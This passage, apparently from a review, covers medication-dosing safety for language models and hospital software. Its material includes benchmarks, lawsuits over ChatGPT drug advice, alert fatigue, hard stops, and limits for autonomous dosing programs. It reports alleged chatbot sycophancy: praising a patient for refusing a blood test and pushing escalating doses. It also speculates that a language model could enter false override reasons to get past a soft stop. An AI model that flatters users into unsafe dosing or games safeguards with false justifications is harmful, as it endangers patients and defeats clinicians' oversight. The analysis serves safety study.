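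Developers train language models first to continue text in the most probable way and then to give answers that people like. Neither goal reflects how much worse one missed emergency can be than many unnecessary checks. Sivanathan and colleagues conclude from this that a model may be able to produce the right answer but not the question that would lead to it. They cite an experiment with 1,298 members of the public, in which GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ identified the relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when they received a complete description, but in under 34.5% when people described the problem themselves. In 1,000 simulated consultations about headaches, the share of cases in which models indicated that they could not decide rose only from 5.2% to 13.8% after 80% of the information was removed.

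The same problem can arise with doses, because a safe dose may depend on a kidney test or a second medicine that the patient has not mentioned. DoseBench only partly supports the argument. GPT-4o-mini recognized 9.5% of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous, but GPT-5.6-terra recognized 78.6%, so newer models may be much better at noticing missing information. Kousar and colleagues made this easier by offering "ambiguous" as one of the three answers. They did not test whether a model would then ask for the missing fact, a step Sivanathan and colleagues consider essential.

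### Errors that could raise a dose

The most basic errors involve arithmetic and units. To answer a question about taking three 200 mg ibuprofen tablets, a model must calculate that they contain 600 mg, which is more than the label allows at once. DoseBench scores only the final decision, so its results do not show how many false approvals came from multiplication errors and how many from ignoring a rule.

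Keeping track of earlier doses is harder. Suppose someone takes 1,000 mg of Extra Strength Tylenol at 2 p.m., 8 p.m. and 2 a.m., and asks at 8 a.m. about taking another. Six hours is long enough between doses, but a fourth dose would bring the 24-hour total to 4,000 mg, above the label's limit of 3,000 mg, so the person should wait until 2 p.m. A model that checks only the interval, or restarts the count at midnight, will wrongly approve the dose. Only 13 DoseBench questions are mainly about the 24-hour total, too few for a reliable error rate.

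Ignoring kidney function when setting a dose can be dangerous because the drug may build up in the body. In *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function*, Barbonus, Sultzer and Bertsche (2026) gave four chatbots the drug lists and kidney function of 100 older hospital patients in Germany and asked whether any doses needed changing. They asked in two languages and on two dates, which produced 1,600 answers. A pharmacist scored each answer for accuracy, completeness and sources, and separately rated the harm it might cause.

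ChatGPT, Copilot and Scite gave worse answers for patients with poorer kidney function, though the correlations were weak (0.22 to 0.36 in absolute value). Possible harm was somewhat more clearly linked to poorer kidney function, but on average it was no worse than mild. Only eight patients had severely reduced kidney function and none had kidney failure, so the study included few of the hardest cases. Barbonus and colleagues published the results in June 2026 but collected the answers in October 2024, from systems that included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The GPT-4o version listed in the paper is dated three weeks after the last answer was collected, so the exact model is uncertain.

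To catch interactions between drugs, a model must consider the patient's whole list of medicines. *RxSafeBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests this by hiding interactions and contraindications (reasons not to give a drug) in simulated consultations. In an early evaluation, *Large language models management of complex medication regimens*, intensive-care clinicians reviewed drug plans for eight complex patients from four models that are now long out of date (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2). Depending on the model, between 16.3% and 57.1% of the plans contained a life-threatening recommendation.

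A model may give outdated dose limits because its training data end on a particular date. The GPT-4o version named in the kidney study had data up to October 2023, so a year later it could have missed label changes made after that date unless it searched for them. Training data also include old documents, so a model could have learned both the current US limit for citalopram and the higher former European one, and could give either. Neither DoseBench nor the kidney study measures errors from outdated limits separately.

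A model may also accept or supply a false detail about the patient. In one experiment that Sivanathan and colleagues cite, researchers put an invented laboratory result, physical sign or diagnosis into a prompt, and models built on the false detail in 50% to 82% of cases. If the invented detail were a low drug level, the obvious response would be to raise the dose. Models make a related error on the DoseBench questions with missing facts when they approve another 500 mg although the question doesn't state when the person took the last dose. Such an answer in effect supplies the missing detail that enough time has passed.

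Finally, a model can give in to a patient who wants a higher dose. Developers train chatbots to be agreeable, and Sivanathan and colleagues cite research in which training models to be warmer made them more likely to endorse a user's mistaken belief, especially when the user was distressed. That research does not report how often models give in to requests for higher doses. The best-documented examples of chatbots giving in to users about drugs come from lawsuits.

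### Tests on psychiatric drugs

Tests of language models in psychiatry have mostly examined which drug a model chooses. *PsychBench* (2025) gave models patients' records and a list of candidate drugs, and most models matched the reference first choice only about 10% of the time. Psychiatrists often disagree with each other, so a mismatch is not necessarily an error, but 10% is very low for a system that might choose a drug and then raise its dose.

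*Almost Clinical* (2026), which examined psychiatric records written by language models, provides more direct evidence about doses. It found that doses varied without clear justification and tended to be near or above the top of the recommended range. This was most noticeable for lamotrigine, a mood stabilizer and epilepsy drug, and quetiapine, an antipsychotic that one model, Llama, repeatedly suggested in unsuitable situations. No clinician had asked for a dose in these records, so the findings show a tendency in the models' writing, not how often their dosing advice would be wrong.

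The answer can also depend on who seems to be asking. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), a November audit of 41 models, found that clinicians tended to get specific doses, such as 0.5 to 2 mg of the antipsychotic risperidone as an add-on treatment, while patients and caregivers got vaguer wording. Models recommended lisdexamfetamine, the only drug with US approval for binge-eating disorder, in 92% of answers to clinicians who asked an open question about treatment, but only 18% of answers to patients. Vaguer answers probably give limited protection, since a patient can claim to be a doctor.

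Specialized models have had even less testing. *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions* (2026), which concerns the antidepressant escitalopram, reports no earlier study of whether such a model could answer patients' questions about psychiatric medication. A test of dose escalation would need to do more than pose such questions. A study could describe a patient whose score has worsened since the last increase, leave out that he cannot sit still, and record whether the model asks about restlessness or raises the dose again.

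### Technical remedies

Kousar and colleagues tested the most obvious remedy, supplying the drug label, by adding a sheet of dosing facts to each question. Accuracy rose for all eight models, by a median of 3.7 percentage points, but the median change in false approvals was zero. GPT-5.6-terra's accuracy rose from 54.8% to 67.0%, but it still approved 14.9% of prohibited doses. Six models also became worse at recognizing missing information, perhaps because having a rule made them more likely to apply it anyway.

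A reminder to check strength, timing, earlier doses and missing facts reduced false approvals for every model, and for GPT-5.4-mini they fell from 22.8% to zero. However, GPT-5.4-mini then called so many questions ambiguous that its accuracy dropped to 30.9%, worse than answering "yes" every time. Using the reminder and the fact sheet together was a reasonable compromise for GPT-5.6-terra, with 62.2% correct and 12.3% false approvals.

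In hospitals, a model can retrieve relevant reference text for each case. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* tested this on 91 prescribing errors across 16 specialties. A pharmacist using the retrieval system was 61% accurate, better than either alone. On errors that could cause serious harm, the pharmacist was 1.5 times as accurate with the system as without it. The comparison with a pharmacist alone does not show how much of the improvement came from retrieval and how much from having any model as a second reader.

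Using a separate program for the calculation should eliminate arithmetic mistakes, but the program first has to extract the right numbers from the question. Kousar and colleagues built a simple one that searched for drug names, doses and times using fixed text patterns. It could process only 38 of the 230 questions and got 13 of those right, or 5.7% of the total. In most of the others, it could not extract the timing. It also normally checked the label's recommended dose instead of the dose the person proposed, so it could not detect when someone was taking too much at once. A fairer test would have a language model extract the facts and a program apply the rules. Some developers of heart-failure software combine the two in a similar way.

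A second model could check the first, but it would help only if the two made different mistakes. Asking the same model again is unlikely to be enough. GPT-5.6-terra's five answers to a DoseBench question agreed 93.6% of the time on average, although its final answer was wrong for 45% of the questions. Yang and colleagues suggest that the leading models in RxBench tend to make the same errors, but they infer this from the models' similar scores, and models with similar scores can fail on different questions. The hospital test with 91 errors is the closest evidence in favor of a checker, but in that test the model checked prescriptions alongside a pharmacist.

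Training on material that clinicians have reviewed has had mixed results. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on about 2,500 prescription reviews, and its score for written reviews rose by nearly 30%, putting it first among the models tested. But the training and test questions both came from pharmacists' textbooks, so part of the gain may be due to the model learning how those books phrase their answers.

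*SafeMed-R1* (Ding, Bian and colleagues, 2026) used the same base model and far more training material, keeping 311,088 questions with worked answers after a review by 160 physicians. At least two clinicians approved every item within two months. If the 160 physicians shared the work equally, each would have given about 90 approvals per working day, so many of the checks must have been brief. After training, unsafe answers to deliberately harmful requests fell by only about 3% to 5%. In a separate comparison on 30 written cases about medication safety, experts rated the model's answers about as correct as those of first- and second-year resident doctors, and safer.

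### People who followed a chatbot's advice at home

Several lawsuits claim that ChatGPT's advice on drugs injured or killed someone. The courts have not decided whether it did. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, says that the chatbot is no substitute for medical care and that GPT-4o, the version involved in the two deaths described here, is no longer available.

Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student in California, died in May 2025. His parents' lawsuit attributes his death to a combination of alcohol, the sedative Xanax and the herbal drug kratom. According to Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose*, the lawsuit says ChatGPT at first refused to discuss drug use but began giving advice after the release of GPT-4o in 2024. On the night he died, Nelson felt sick after taking kratom, and ChatGPT allegedly suggested 0.25 to 0.5 mg of Xanax.

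Accounts of that exchange differ on whether ChatGPT suggested Xanax unprompted. Engadget reports the family's claim that it did, while Futurism's *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT Medical Advice That Allegedly Killed College Student* reports that Nelson had asked whether Xanax would help. A chat log in the complaint includes a warning against adding alcohol, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI faces grim lawsuit over ChatGPT’s alleged role in teen overdose*, but the lawsuit alleges that the chatbot never mentioned a risk of death. Futurism also reports an allegation that ChatGPT pushed increasingly dangerous amounts and combinations of drugs, which would be a form of dose escalation.

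The case of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with epilepsy, involves a dose reduction. The official cause of her death in February 2026 was sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT designed a plan to cut her lamotrigine from 400 mg a day to zero in about 25 days, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. It also alleges that the chatbot praised her for refusing a blood test that could have revealed her falling drug level, and that her level after death was a fifth of the therapeutic minimum. Sudden death also occurs in people who take their epilepsy drugs, so these allegations would not settle the cause even if the family proved them.

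The New York Times reviewed Wan's chat logs, and Hindustan Times' *Woman dies after ChatGPT allegedly advised her to reduce epilepsy medication* summarizes the findings. Wan raised concerns about lowering the dose at least 158 times. The chatbot sometimes told her to consult a professional, but often did not. When she became confused four days into the reduction, it described the confusion as her brain returning to its own rhythm. The error resembles the akathisia loop in reverse, because the chatbot treated a possible warning sign as progress and the dose change continued.

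David Rosenthal, 39, alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medications, gave him dosing instructions and reassured him when he ignored his doctor. He says he was in the hospital with mental health problems soon afterward (CBS News, *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*, 2026).

Three lawsuits cannot show how often such harm occurs. OpenAI has said that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, and nobody counts the people who avoid an overdose because of its answers.

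Wan's parents argue that OpenAI should have prohibited prescription advice. They point out that under its published rules for model behavior, users cannot override the ban on reproducing copyrighted text, but the guidance on medical advice has less force. A complete ban would prevent a chatbot from designing a plan like Wan's, but also from telling someone that 2,000 mg of paracetamol is too much to take at once. A narrower rule could forbid plans to change a prescribed dose while allowing warnings about unsafe doses, but the model would have to tell plans from warnings reliably, even after months of conversation with a user who wants a different answer.

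## Warnings and order blocks: a 39-fold overdose and a trial stopped early

Hospitals already use software simpler than a language model to catch unsafe doses by checking each order against a set of rules. If an order breaks a rule, a soft stop shows a warning that the person ordering can dismiss, while a hard stop blocks the order until someone else or another process releases it. Developers could use the same safeguards to control software that raises doses by itself. In ordinary prescribing, repeated warnings failed to prevent a 39-fold overdose, and a hard stop blocked orders so effectively that an ethics board ended its trial early.

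### How one tablet became 39

In 2013 a children's hospital at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) gave a 16-year-old boy about 39 antibiotic tablets instead of the correct dose of one. Robert Wachter, a senior physician at UCSF, centered his book *The Digital Doctor* on the case. In UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015), he argued that if this could happen at a leading hospital with the best computer system available, it could happen anywhere.

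The patient, Pablo Garcia, was a boy with a rare genetic disease that causes repeated infections. He was in the hospital for a colonoscopy, and his evening medicines included one tablet of Septra, a common antibiotic. *Wachter's Digital Doctor explores the dark side of health IT* (Salber, 2015), a review of Wachter's book, explains how the error began. A resident (a doctor in training) had entered the order in milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and a pharmacist asked her to change it to 160 mg, or one tablet. She typed 160, but the software kept the earlier unit, so the new order was for 160 mg per kg, or one tablet for every kilogram the boy weighed. Salber gives the total as 38.5 tablets, which implies a weight of about 38.5 kg and a dose of 6,160 mg.

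The order still had to get past several checks.

| Check | What it compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Warning to the doctor | The dose with the usual range | She dismissed it |
| Pharmacist's review | The new order with what the patient should get | He approved it |
| Dispensing robot | The tablets with the order | It packed them |
| Nurse's barcode scan | The tablets with the order | They matched |

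The resident, Jenny Lucca, had learned to expect pointless warnings. According to *The Doctor*, a chapter of *The Digital Doctor*, even an order for Tylenol every four hours for a feverish child triggered one. According to another chapter, *The Pharmacist*, the pharmacist Benjamin Chan had to approve every drug order for the children's service. He had just asked Lucca for a correction, so her new order for the same drug probably looked like the correction.

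The robot and the barcode scan could not have caught the mistake, because they only checked the tablets against the order, which was wrong. The robot also replaced a pharmacist who might have hesitated while counting out 39 tablets.

The nurse, Brooke Levitt, was working on an unfamiliar ward and thought the dose looked large, according to GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016). She considered asking the head nurse, who was busy. Then she scanned the first tablet, the computer confirmed the dose, and she wondered whether the boy was in a research program. His mother had told him to expect a lot of pills before the procedure, so he did not object. The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016) reports that he later became anxious and mildly confused and felt numb all over. Hours after taking the tablets, he had a seizure and stopped breathing,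 but he survived.

The Hospitalist adds that the software flagged the dose at each stage and that a person let it stand each time. This can't be quite right for the nurse, whose scan confirmed the dose. The software could recognize the dose as too high, but staff could dismiss its warnings, and there was no hard stop to block the order. Hospitals that treat rare diseases and run drug trials have a reason to avoid hard stops, because some of their patients need unusual doses. Levitt's guess about a research program was sensible in such a place. However, even a generous hard limit, such as ten times the usual dose, would have blocked this order and presumably very few legitimate ones.

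### How often clinicians dismiss warnings

Lucca's response to the warning was normal. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which clinicians overrode 46% to 96% of alerts. In many of the studies, pharmacists or doctors then examined patients' records to judge whether the overrides were appropriate.

| Type of alert | Share overridden | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
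|---|---|---|
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 12–88% |
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Drug interaction | 56–96% | 0–95% |

(The review's own summary gives 27% as the lowest share of appropriate overrides for kidney alerts, but its table includes a study that found 12%.)

The override rate alone is a poor measure of safety. Two of the studies, both from intensive care, had similar override rates for dose alerts (93% and 97%), but reviewers judged 89% of the overrides appropriate in the first study and only 44% in the second. If those judgments hold for all the alerts, clinicians wrongly dismissed about 10 of every 100 dose alerts in the first study and 54 of every 100 in the second. Differences in the patients, the alerts or the reviewers' criteria could explain the gap.

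Newer reviews have not narrowed the range much. A 2024 meta-analysis, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems*, put the average override rate for interaction alerts at 90%. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, put it at 80%, with inappropriate overrides ranging from 3% to over 90%. Only five of the 44 studies they reviewed measured patient outcomes. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, a review of research through 2024, also starts from the premise that the effect on patients is unproven.

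The usual explanation for high override rates is alert fatigue, a decline in attention after many irrelevant warnings. Consistent with this, *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* reports that prescribers who had triggered more than 20 alerts about drugs and kidney function overrode 90.5% of them, while those who had triggered fewer overrode 70% on average. But a doctor who sees many of these alerts may also have many patients with stable kidney disease, for whom the alerts are less informative. Reviewers judged only 29% of the overrides they examined appropriate, often because the patient's kidney function had dipped only temporarily.

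Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* that researchers rarely establish whether fatigue is present. Of 22 systematic reviews they examined, only one defined how to measure it, and most counted alerts or overrides. Clinicians who were tired of alerts in general would dismiss every type at a similar rate. If they dismiss one type more than others, they may have misjudged its importance, or the alert may be badly designed. Showing fewer alerts helps a tired clinician but not one who misunderstands the risk. Ray and colleagues propose defining fatigue as a lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline.

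### Why most alerts are false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when dangerous orders are rare. Suppose that 5 orders in every 1,000 are dangerous, and that the software flags 90% of dangerous orders and 10% of safe ones. Among 10,000 orders there are 50 dangerous ones, of which it flags 45. It also flags 995 of the 9,950 safe orders. The clinicians therefore see 1,040 alerts, and about 4 in 100 are true. In general, the share of alerts that are true is

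$$\frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f}$$

where $p$ is the share of orders that are dangerous, $d$ is the share of dangerous orders that the software detects and $f$ is the share of safe orders that it flags by mistake.

If the software caught every dangerous order, the share of alerts that are true would rise only from 4.3% to 4.8%. Cutting false alarms from 10% of safe orders to 1% would raise that share from 4.3% to 31%.

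A detector that misses more dangerous orders can protect more patients if clinicians pay attention to its alerts. If clinicians dismissed 90% of the 1,040 alerts without distinguishing true from false, they would stop only four or five of the 50 dangerous orders. A stricter rule that flags 60% of dangerous orders and 0.5% of safe ones would produce about 80 alerts, 30 of them true. If clinicians acted on 80% of those, they would stop 24 dangerous orders. In practice, clinicians don't dismiss alerts at random, and some would notice a grossly excessive dose, but the San Francisco case shows that they can miss even a 39-fold error.

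Real alert systems can be almost as imprecise as the first example. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* describes a system that produced 39,286 alerts for 374,133 drug orders, or about one for every ten orders. Reviewers judged only 28 of 382 alerts (7.3%) clinically relevant, but they had chosen the drugs whose alerts doctors overrode most, so the share for all alerts was probably higher. Screening out unimportant warnings before doctors see them may help. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* reports that doctors accepted 40% of interaction alerts in primary care practices that did this. But reviewers judged 32% of the overrides they examined inappropriate, and some of these exposed patients to heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure.

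### Filters that learn which alerts matter

Machine learning can cut false alarms by estimating which orders are unusual for a particular patient. *The potential for leveraging machine learning to filter medication alerts* found that such a filter could remove 54% of alerts at one medical center. More recent systems have reportedly achieved much larger reductions.

Sheba Medical Center in Israel uses MedAware, a commercial program that flags unusual prescriptions. According to *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm*, a January 2026 collection of case studies, MedAware produced almost 100 times fewer alerts than the hospital's old rules. Its alerts were five times as likely to be clinically relevant and led to over eight times as many changes to prescriptions. If the last figure is a rate per alert, which seems likely, doctors changed about one-twelfth as many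 prescriptions in total. Some of the missing changes may have been unnecessary, but others may have prevented harm, so the comparison doesn't show which system protected patients better. In Boston, 68% of MedAware's alerts concerned orders that the existing software had not flagged, so the two might work best together.

MedGuard, another learned system, flagged 2.28% of 438,596 prescriptions, and doctors accepted 57% of its roughly 10,000 recommendations, according to *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* (2025). Doctors usually override a far larger share of alerts. However, they could accept a MedGuard recommendation by adding a missing diagnosis to the record, which may leave the prescription unchanged. The acceptance rate therefore includes record corrections as well as safer prescribing.

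Jeong, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System*, combined a machine learning model with written rules for anticoagulants, drugs that prevent blood clots and can cause serious bleeding. The rules covered single doses, maximum daily doses, treatment length, weight, kidney function and 1,129 drug interactions. Any order that broke a rule triggered an alert, whatever the model predicted, and the model could also catch errors that the rules missed. This design prevents a faulty model from suppressing rule-based alerts, but it produces more alerts.

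Pharmacists at three South Korean hospitals reviewed every anticoagulant order during short test periods and found no errors that the system had missed. The results from two of the hospitals also show how much an alert's usefulness depends on the number of errors.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Orders reviewed | 466 | 966 |
| Orders that needed a pharmacist to intervene | 12 (2.6%) | 82 (8.5%) |
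| Alerts | 88 | 310 |
| Share of alerts that needed intervention | 14% | 26% |
| Share of other orders flagged | 17% | 26% |

Alerts at Hospital B were almost twice as likely to need action because there were more errors to find, even though the system flagged a larger share of the acceptable orders there. A vendor that reports only the share of alerts that need action can make a system look better by testing it where prescribing errors are more common.

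Some filters learn from prescribers' past responses and hide the alerts that they usually dismiss. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* notes that overriding can become a habit. A filter trained on those responses can learn the habit along with the good judgments. If the doctors in San Francisco routinely dismissed antibiotic dose warnings, such a filter could have hidden the warning about 38.5 tablets. Jeong and colleagues avoided part of this problem by training on pharmacists' later corrections. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a July 2026 review, found that learned suppression and ranking alerts by severity had both proved feasible, but only in single-site studies.

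### A block that worked too well

The most direct answer to ignored warnings is to block the order. In *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe a randomized trial of this approach that they and their colleagues ran at two University of Pennsylvania hospitals and published in 2010. The trial tested a block on prescribing warfarin, an anticoagulant, together with the antibiotic that the boy in San Francisco received, a combination that makes bleeding much more likely. It did not test a limit on dose.

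Nearly 2,000 clinicians, mostly residents, took part. In the control group, a pharmacist telephoned anyone who ordered the two drugs together, which was already standard practice. In the other group, the computer blocked the order. A clinician who thought the antibiotic was urgent had to call the pharmacy, while one whose patient needed it to prevent a particular type of pneumonia could say so in the alert window. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, calls this a "nearly hard stop" because overriding it was possible but deliberately inconvenient.

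The researchers counted a response as desirable if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 57% of the 194 alerts in the blocked group. In the control group, the computer silently recorded 148 orders that would have set off the alert, and clinicians did not reorder the drug after 13.5% of them. After adjustment, clinicians in the blocked group had 88% lower odds of reordering it.

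However, four patients in the blocked group did not get treatment on time. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, never received it to prevent infection. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. The researchers found no infection or blood clot that the delays could have caused, but the ethics board judged the delays serious enough to end the trial after about six months, a month early. The board had at first doubted that the trial was ethical, because it was so sure the block would work that it did not want to deny it to the control group.

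The alerts in the blocked group involved 52 patients, so about one in 13 had a delay that concerned the board. That is a high rate, but 52 patients are too few for a reliable estimate. The main measure of success also made the block look better than it was, because it could count a doctor giving up on an order the patient needed as a desirable response. Strom and Schinnar did not know how many bleeds the block had prevented, so they could not say whether it did more good than harm.

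Even this block lost some of its effect over time. The share of desirable responses was highest in the first three months and then fell steadily, close to the pattern Ray and colleagues propose as a definition of alert fatigue. After the trial, the hospitals went back to telephone calls from pharmacists. About 300 patients a year still received both drugs, sometimes for good reasons.

The interaction block left no permitted dose of the second drug. A dose limit should cause fewer delays of this kind, because a doctor whose order is too high can immediately enter a lower dose. But a patient who needs more than the limit allows faces the same delay, and in an emergency even a short telephone call may take too long.

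### How to build a dose limit

A single maximum can't catch every dangerous dose. A well-designed system combines several limits, each suited to a different error.

| Limit | Error it can catch | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum single dose | A wrong unit or decimal point | 1,000 mg of paracetamol at once |
| Maximum daily dose | A correct dose given too often | 6 mg of cariprazine a day |
| Maximum cumulative dose | Overlapping orders that are each acceptable | 4 g of paracetamol in any 24 hours |
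| Maximum step | A sudden change | A vasopressor dose that jumps within minutes |
| Minimum interval | An increase before the last one has taken full effect | 14 days between cariprazine increases |
| Adjustment for weight | An adult dose for a small patient | 60 mg of paracetamol per kg a day |
| Adjustment for kidney function | A normal dose that builds up in the blood | A lower maximum when clearance falls |

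A case on PSNet, a US patient-safety website, shows why a maximum single dose is not enough. A patient was meant to take 500 mg of the epilepsy drug phenytoin once a day. The prescribing software filled in "three times daily" by default, and a resident unfamiliar with the system missed it. Each dose was as intended, so only a daily limit could have caught the error. The software had an alert for unusually high phenytoin doses, but alert fatigue contributed to the failure. After two days the patient had trouble walking, and his mother called the medical team. Tripling the dose of phenytoin can raise its blood level far more than threefold.

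The error can also be in the dose itself. Patient Safety Solutions describes a child in England who received ten times the intended dose of the anticoagulant dalteparin on five occasions over three days. A junior doctor had entered the prescription electronically. A hard limit on single doses could have stopped the first injection, and a cumulative limit could at least have stopped the later ones.

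To apply a cumulative limit, software has to add up the doses a patient has actually received from every order. Cabrera-Diaz, Zaugg and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation and outcome of an electronic tool for detection of paracetamol overdose*, studied a Swiss hospital's tool that flagged patients who received more than 4 g or 60 mg per kg in 24 hours. The weight limit is stricter for anyone under about 67 kg. A 50 kg patient reaches it at 3 g, so four 1 g doses a day would exceed it by a third without exceeding the 4 g limit.

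Weight-based limits fail if the recorded weight is wrong. *A Weighty Mistake* (Bokser, 2013) discusses this problem through the case of a 17-month-old girl. If someone enters a 10 kg toddler's weight in pounds, the same mistake as in the morphine example, the software records 22 kg, and a limit of 15 mg per kg rises from 150 mg to 330 mg. The software calculates the dose from the same weight, so an order for 330 mg passes the check. A fixed maximum dose for the child's age could catch this, as could a warning that 22 kg is implausible for a toddler.

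Kidney adjustments have a similar weakness because they depend on a laboratory result that may be old. When Jeong and colleagues first tested their anticoagulant rules, the software sometimes retrieved outdated results, which they corrected before the main tests. A safe rule must also set a maximum age for the result and specify what to do without a recent one, such as refusing any increase until the patient has a new blood test.

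The limit must also apply to the right product. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US nonprofit, describes a fatal case in *Small Effort, Big Payoff… Automated Maximum Dose Alerts with Hard Stops*. A doctor ordered conventional amphotericin B, an antifungal drug, at a dose suitable only for a different formulation and more than three times the maximum. The software displayed a warning to check that the dose did not exceed 1.5 mg per kg, but the warning disappeared when the doctor pressed Enter. A pharmacist also missed the error, and the patient's heart stopped within three hours of the infusion. The software had the correct limit, so better medical knowledge would not have helped. ISMP argues for hard stops at catastrophic doses.

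Many systems can combine a low soft limit, which flags doses that are unusual but sometimes right, with a higher hard limit, which blocks doses that almost no patient should get. Balasuriya, Vyles and Bakerman (2017), in *Computerized dose range checking using hard and soft stop alerts*, compared prescribing before and after a children's intensive care unit introduced such limits. Alerts rose, but prescribing errors fell. Other changes on the unit may have contributed, and the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the hard limits alone.

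Hospitals also set soft and hard limits on infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a vein at a set rate. Each pump stores a library of drugs with their concentrations and limits. A nurse can confirm a rate above a soft limit but has to reprogram the pump if the rate exceeds a hard one. Both limits depend on the nurse choosing the right entry. PSQH's *Unintended Consequences of Smart Pumps* describes a nurse who unknowingly selected the anesthesia entry for fentanyl, a powerful opioid, instead of the standard nursing entry. An update had accidentally made the anesthesia entries available to nurses. Those entries had their own limits, so the pump didn't apply the nursing limits, even though the update hadn't removed them. The patient got too much fentanyl but recovered quickly after staff stopped the pump.

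Such faults are easy to miss until someone tests for them. The Patient Safety Authority, a Pennsylvania agency, advises hospitals to test their prescribing systems regularly and supplies a list of unsafe orders based on errors that seriously harmed patients. Staff can enter these orders for fictional patients and see which ones the software stops. The test should also include correct but unusual orders, because a system that blocked every order would pass a test made up only of unsafe ones.

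### Limits for software that gives the orders

Software does not get tired, so a program that writes its own orders could obey every warning. That would remove one cause of the San Francisco overdose, but it would also block many safe orders. In the earlier example, 1,040 of 10,000 orders triggered an alert and only 45 of those were dangerous. If the software cancelled every flagged increase, it would prevent 45 dangerous orders and leave 995 patients without an increase that was safe for them. Waiting a few days for a second opinion may do little harm when doctors are raising a drug's dose over several weeks, but it could be fatal in septic shock.

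The software could instead send flagged orders to a clinician, but the clinician would then see about 23 alerts for each dangerous order, and alert fatigue would return. Reviewers may also trust the software's advice too readily. When software gives the orders, designers therefore need to replace soft stops with definite instructions. For each rule, they need to decide in advance whether the software must keep the old dose, choose a lower one or call someone, and how quickly that person must answer.

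Some software could also get around a soft stop. In the Pennsylvania trial, clinicians could bypass the block without a pharmacist by stating that the patient needed the antibiotic to prevent pneumonia, and they did so for only seven alerts. A language model with access to the same window might enter that reason whenever it classifies the drug as necessary, even if the patient is not at risk of pneumonia. It could just as easily enter "will monitor", the most common reason clinicians give for overriding alerts. A better rule would release the order only after the software had scheduled the blood test and named the person who will act on the result.

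Hard maximums are easier to transfer to automated dosing because they don't depend on anyone's attention. They should run in a separate program that the dosing software can't change. Otherwise one fault could disable both, which is also a danger with insulin devices. Even a separate program can still fail to protect the patient if both programs read the same wrong weight. The San Francisco order passed two later checks because they compared the tablets with the order and had no independent information about the correct dose.

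Limits on the size and frequency of dose changes matter more for software than for doctors, because software can adjust a dose as often as new data arrive. Suppose a program may raise a dose by no more than 25% at a time. Twelve weekly increases would multiply the dose by 1.25<sup>12</sup>, or almost 15. If increases had to be at least four weeks apart, the program could make only three in that time, and the dose would about double. The dose would still keep rising, so the program also needs a limit on the total increase before a clinician examines the patient. For drugs such as opioids and vasopressors, the program needs limits on reductions as well.

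A limit based on the patient's previous dose could also catch some errors that a person would notice but software might otherwise miss. Levitt doubted the dose because 39 tablets looked absurd, even though she did not know the correct number. If the boy's record showed that he normally took one tablet, a rule against more than doubling a dose without review would have stopped the order, regardless of the drug or unit. The rule would not protect a patient taking a drug for the first time, or one whose earlier dose was already wrong.

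Software that gives its own orders is easier to test than the people on a ward. Developers can run it on thousands of fictional patients with wrong weights, missing kidney results and duplicate orders, and count how often an unsafe dose gets through. Wachter was struck that Boeing engineers sat behind pilots for thousands of hours of testing before releasing a cockpit design. Hospitals can also check what happens after release. In *Automated identification of antibiotic overdoses and adverse drug events*, Kirkendall, Kouril and Dexheimer (2016) matched prescribing alerts with records of the doses patients received. The same comparison could detect an autonomous program that stays within the limits on each order but gives a patient too much in total.

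## Clinician sign-off: experiments on doctors who review AI advice

A dose can be within every limit and still be wrong for the patient. For such cases, developers and hospitals usually rely on a clinician's sign-off, which protects patients only if the clinician notices the error. Researchers have tested whether doctors notice errors by giving them deliberately wrong advice.

### Intensive care doctors and dosing advice

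A group at Imperial College London that includes creators of the AI Clinician, the sepsis program, ran two experiments on dosing. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive care doctors each worked through 16 cases on a computer and prescribed fluid and a vasopressor. Depending on the case, they saw no advice, what colleagues had prescribed, a dose suggested by AI, or the AI's dose with a list of the patient data that had influenced it most.

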